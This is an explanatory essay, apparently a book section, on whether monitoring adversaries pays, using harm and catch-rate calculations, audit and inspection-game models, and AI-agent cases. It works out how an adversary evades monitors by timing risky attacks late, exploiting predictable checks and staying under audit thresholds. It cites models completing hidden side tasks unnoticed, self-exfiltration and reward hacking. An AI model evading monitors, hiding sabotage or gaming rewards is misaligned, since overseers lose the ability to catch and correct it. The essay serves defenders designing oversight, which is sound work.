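A monitor is worth running if the harm it prevents outweighs the money and time it takes. To estimate that harm, an operator has to compare the attack an adversary would choose with the monitor running to the one the same adversary would choose without it.

### One attempt

Suppose an adversary has a single attempt and three possible attacks. Whenever the monitor catches an attack, someone stops it before it does any harm. Then

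expected harm = harm if the attack succeeds × (1 − catch rate).

With invented numbers, this gives:

| Attack | Harm if it succeeds | Catch rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Moderate | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Subtle | 3 | 2% | 2.94 |

An adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible chooses the blatant attack when there is no monitor and the moderate one when there is. The monitor therefore cuts expected harm from 100 to 10, although it misses half of the moderate attacks. Of that 90-unit reduction, 80 units come from pushing the adversary towards a weaker attack and only 10 from catching half of those attacks.

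Improving the monitor helps only where it affects the adversary's choice. Catching 99% of blatant attacks instead of 95% would change nothing, because the adversary isn't making them. Catching 80% of moderate attacks would cut their expected harm to 4, but the adversary would return to blatant attacks, whose expected harm is still 5.

### Repeated attempts

Many adversaries can keep going until the monitor catches them. If the catch rate is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, then

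expected total harm = harm per success × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate.

The total harm is about 5 for the blatant attack, 20 for the moderate one and 147 for the subtle one. The subtle attack is the least harmful in a single attempt but the most harmful over repeated attempts, because it succeeds 49 times on average before the monitor catches it.

A limit on the number of attempts changes the ranking again:

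| Attempts allowed | Blatant | Moderate | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 27 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 93 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 | 147 |

The subtle attack overtakes the moderate one at eight attempts. An operator who changes passwords, rotates staff or replaces a system often enough to prevent that many attempts can therefore make slow theft unattractive without detecting any more of it.

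With ten attempts, an adversary can do even better by mixing the attacks. The best plan is eight subtle attacks followed by two moderate ones, for an expected total of about 35. Being caught early would forfeit many later opportunities, so the adversary does better to save the riskier attacks for the end, when few opportunities remain. This is a reason to watch people more closely just before their access ends, for example after they resign.

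Periodic audits also limit a long series of subtle attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of finding any given deficiency in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. Auditing after every ten subtle attacks, with a 32% chance of exposing the adversary each time, would reduce the expected total from 147 to about 61. Auditing after every five would reduce it to about 37.

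The book recommends better detection or better-targeted inspections over hiring more auditors. But by its own formula, perfect detection would raise the chance of catching the adversary in each audit only to 40%, while inspecting 16 controls instead of 8 would raise it to 64%. The advice makes sense mainly because automated checks are cheap.

All these totals apply only if the monitor judges each attempt separately. A monitor that added up evidence across attempts, as with the shifted sensor readings, could catch a long series of subtle attacks much sooner.

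Figures on real fraud also suggest that losses are much larger when fraud goes undetected for longer. In the ACFE survey, frauds that came to light within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Frauds discovered through surveillance had typically run for 6 months, while those that employers learned about from the police had run for 24. Organisations that held surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that didn't, but they may also have been better run in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

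### When hiding doesn't pay

An adversary who attacks more gently gains time before detection but does less harm per hour. Hiding helps the adversary only if the extra time more than makes up for the weaker attack.

In *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018) simulated an attacker who changes the timing of traffic lights to cause jams, as two engineers allegedly did at four junctions in Los Angeles during a strike in 2006. Safety hardware stops the lights from showing green in two crossing directions, so the attacker can cause congestion but not crashes.

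The detector was trained on a month of normal traffic at a simulated junction. It checked 48 minutes of readings at a time and raised an alarm if they were too unlikely for normal traffic. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector raised no false alarms during a second month. It still took about an hour to detect an attack that changed only 4.4% of the signal schedule.

Larger attacks set off the alarm sooner, but they held up more traffic while they lasted, and the total number of vehicles blocked before detection rose steadily with the size of the attack. This attacker's best choice was therefore to do as much damage as possible from the start.

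Laszka and colleagues conclude that the detector makes stealthy attacks essentially pointless. This means it doesn't push the attacker towards weaker attacks. Its whole benefit comes from ending attacks early, so it is of little use if nobody responds. Engineers may have to visit the junctions to reset the hijacked lights, and until then they can only adjust the other lights to relieve the traffic.

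Unlike the traffic attacker, the stealthier attacker in Russo and Proutiere's stock-control experiment gained from hiding. It stayed hidden about three times as long as the less stealthy one, and so would have done roughly three times as much damage in total. It could choose which actions to alter, while the traffic attacker only varied how much of the schedule it changed. A traffic attacker that disguised its changes better might also have gained from hiding.

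### False alarms

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 10,000 of every million innocent actions. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which costs $50,000 at $50 an hour.

In the single-attempt example, the monitor reduced expected harm by 90 units. If a unit of harm costs $1,000, the monitor saves an expected $90,000, but only in a year when there is an adversary. The reviews pay for themselves only if the chance of an adversary that year is above 56%. If a unit costs $100,000, a chance of 0.6% is enough. Reviewers who see thousands of false alarms for every real attack may start to approve cases without checking them carefully, which would make the catch rate used in this calculation too high.

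*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured how much detection suffers when a monitor processes less text. An AI auditor that read records of AI agents' work caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A version that used simple rules to decide when to call the auditor caught 72.8% and flagged 5.9% after tuning, with less than a third as much text processing. Before tuning, it caught only 37% and flagged 13.2%.

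Suppose a company had a million runs a year, 100 of them attacks, and its monitors had the same error rates. The more thorough monitor would catch about nine more attacks than the tuned one and raise about 59,000 more false alarms. Each additional catch would require about 6,800 more reviews, which would cost $34,000 at $5 a review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack could do. Error rates on a company's own work may differ from those on a benchmark.

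Operators can save money by setting detector sensitivity separately for each place they monitor. In their traffic model, Laszka and colleagues look for the settings that minimize the cost of investigating false alarms plus the harm from attacks. Separate settings for each junction led to much lower losses than one setting for all. The separate settings caused slightly more false alarms but allowed much less harm, probably because some junctions matter far more to an attacker than others.

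### Delay and late alarms

A monitor can prevent harm by holding each suspicious action until someone approves it, but this also delays honest work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close oversight can remove the main attraction of AI agents, which is that they work on their own. Reviewing actions afterwards avoids the delay, but it helps only if someone can still undo the damage.

Even a few late responses can cancel most of the benefit. In the single-attempt example, every catch prevented the harm. If every response came too late, the blatant attack would do its full 100 units of harm. The adversary switches back to the blatant attack once the response is late in more than about 6% of catches. The monitor still catches 95% of blatant attacks at that point, so the problem doesn't show up in its catch rate.

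The acceptable delay between a violation and its detection depends on the kind of harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay the *critical time*. For stolen nuclear material, this might be the time needed to turn it into a weapon. For an AI model that copies itself to an outside computer, it may be only the time the transfer takes.

### Why random checks can deter

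An operator who can't check everything can check at random. Game theorists analyse this in *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the subject began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) studies a simple case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and the fine for travelling without one is $60 (both prices are invented). If inspectors check 5% of passengers, dodging the fare costs 5% × $60 = $3 on average, the same as buying a ticket. Passengers who care only about money will all pay if inspectors check more than 5% of passengers, and none will pay if they check fewer.

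The inspectors face a similar choice. If checking a passenger costs $1.20, a check pays for itself only when at least 2% of passengers are travelling without a ticket. The game is in equilibrium when inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2% of passengers travel without a ticket, because neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version of the game in which inspectors receive a fixed reward for each catch instead of the fine. The crime rate then depends only on the cost of an inspection divided by this reward. A heavier penalty reduces the number of inspections but not the crime rate.

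In simulations where people copied others who were doing better, heavy penalties suppressed crime. But when inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference. The simulations always ended with either everyone or nobody breaking the rules, so they are little help in estimating actual crime rates.

The paradox arises because the inspectors stop checking when checks no longer pay. An operator can avoid it by committing to a schedule of random checks whatever they find. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows how well this can work. Suppose an inspector can visit a factory once in three months. The owner gains 1 for each month of undetected violations, and loses 1 and has to stop if the inspector visits during a violation. The inspector commits to the following plan:

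1. Visit in the first month with probability 1/4.
2. If that visit didn't happen, visit in the second month with probability 1/3.
3. If neither visit happened, visit in the third month.

Before the visit, the owner does just as well by obeying the rules as by breaking them, so a slightly higher chance of a visit makes obeying the better choice. After the visit, nothing deters the owner, who breaks the rules in every remaining month. The owner therefore breaks the rules for 0.75 months on average, compared with 3 without inspections, so the plan prevents three quarters of the violations even though the inspector never catches anyone.

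The weakness is that the owner knows when the inspections have run out. Keeping the owner honest for all three months would require a 50% chance of a visit each month, or an average of one and a half visits in total.

Random checks also fail if people can see them coming. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus found that the inspectors were checking about as often as they should in theory, but regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. *Blindfold* (2026) cites a result by Gans and Holden that random oversight deters an AI agent only if the agent can't find out before acting whether someone will check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by suspicious events, so that agents can't behave well only when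 they expect scrutiny.

### Adversaries who don't fear being caught

Deterrence requires that the adversary has something to lose. In a model of arms control that Avenhaus describes, a state gains *d* from an undetected violation and loses *b* from a detected one. It obeys the rules if

catch rate > *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*).

If an adversary would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a catch rate above 50% is enough to deter it. If the loss is a ninth of the gain, the catch rate has to exceed 90%. If the loss is zero, even a 99% catch rate deters nobody, because a failed attempt leaves the adversary no worse off than obeying. The monitor can then only stop attacks or make them less attractive than weaker attacks.

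A late check can be enough to deter an adversary with a lot to lose. Avenhaus considers a year-end inspection that always finds a violation. If the punishment exceeds a whole year's gain, this inspection deters violations on its own, and earlier checks only add false alarms. It would not deter an adversary with nothing to lose, so the operator has to detect that adversary's violation within the critical time.

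Punishment may not deter an AI model as it would a person, but the model can still lose opportunities. If its developer would shut it down after the first alarm, a model whose goals depend on acting later has a reason to hold back now. The threat of shutdown restrains a model only while its later chances are worth more than the present one, so it won't restrain a model that needs to act only once or expects to be replaced next week anyway.

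The chance of success also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed about 4% of its hidden side tasks unnoticed. At that rate, if every failure exposed the model, an attack would be worthwhile only if the gain from success were more than about 24 times the loss from being caught.

During training, developers can shape a model's behaviour with penalties whether or not the threat of them deters it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with rewards from an imperfect scoring program. The models learned to raise their scores by more than their answers improved. With one scoring program, they invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in response to 97% to 100% of test questions.

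Wang and colleagues then audited some of the answers at random. An audited answer received a more reliable score, minus a fine if the original score had been much too generous. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, a 2% chance of a large fine should work as well as a 20% chance of a fine a tenth the size. In the experiment, the frequent small fines worked better. Moving from a 2% to a 20% chance of an audit raised the win rate of the models' answers in comparisons by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

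However, the frequent audits also gave the models ten times as many reliable scores to learn from. This may explain part of their advantage, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that frequent audits deter better.

Random audits were as effective, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold. Wang and colleagues consider this a first sign that models learn to stay under a predictable limit, as the clerk does by padding claims by $35.

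### Checking a new case

Someone deciding whether to monitor a system can start by listing the attacks an adversary might choose, with a rough harm and catch rate for each. The following conditions favour monitoring:

- **The most harmful acts look unusual.** If the worst attack looks like ordinary work, the adversary has no reason to choose a weaker one.
- **The harm needs many steps, and someone adds up the evidence.** If the adversary can repeat a subtle attack, the operator should compare total harm before detection, not harm per attempt.
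- **Someone can respond in time.** A practice attack can show how long it takes to stop the harm after an alarm. For irreversible acts, the monitor has to block the action first.
- **The adversary can't predict the checks.** This includes knowing that the year's inspections are over, or that nobody looks at amounts below a fixed limit.
- **The adversary has something to lose.** Otherwise, the operator should count only the harm that the monitor can physically prevent or make unattractive to attempt.
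- **The savings exceed the cost of the alarms.** The savings are the chance that an adversary is present, multiplied by the difference between the harm it would do unwatched and the harm it would do while monitored. If the chance is unknown, the operator can calculate how high it would have to be for the monitor to break even, and judge whether that is plausible.
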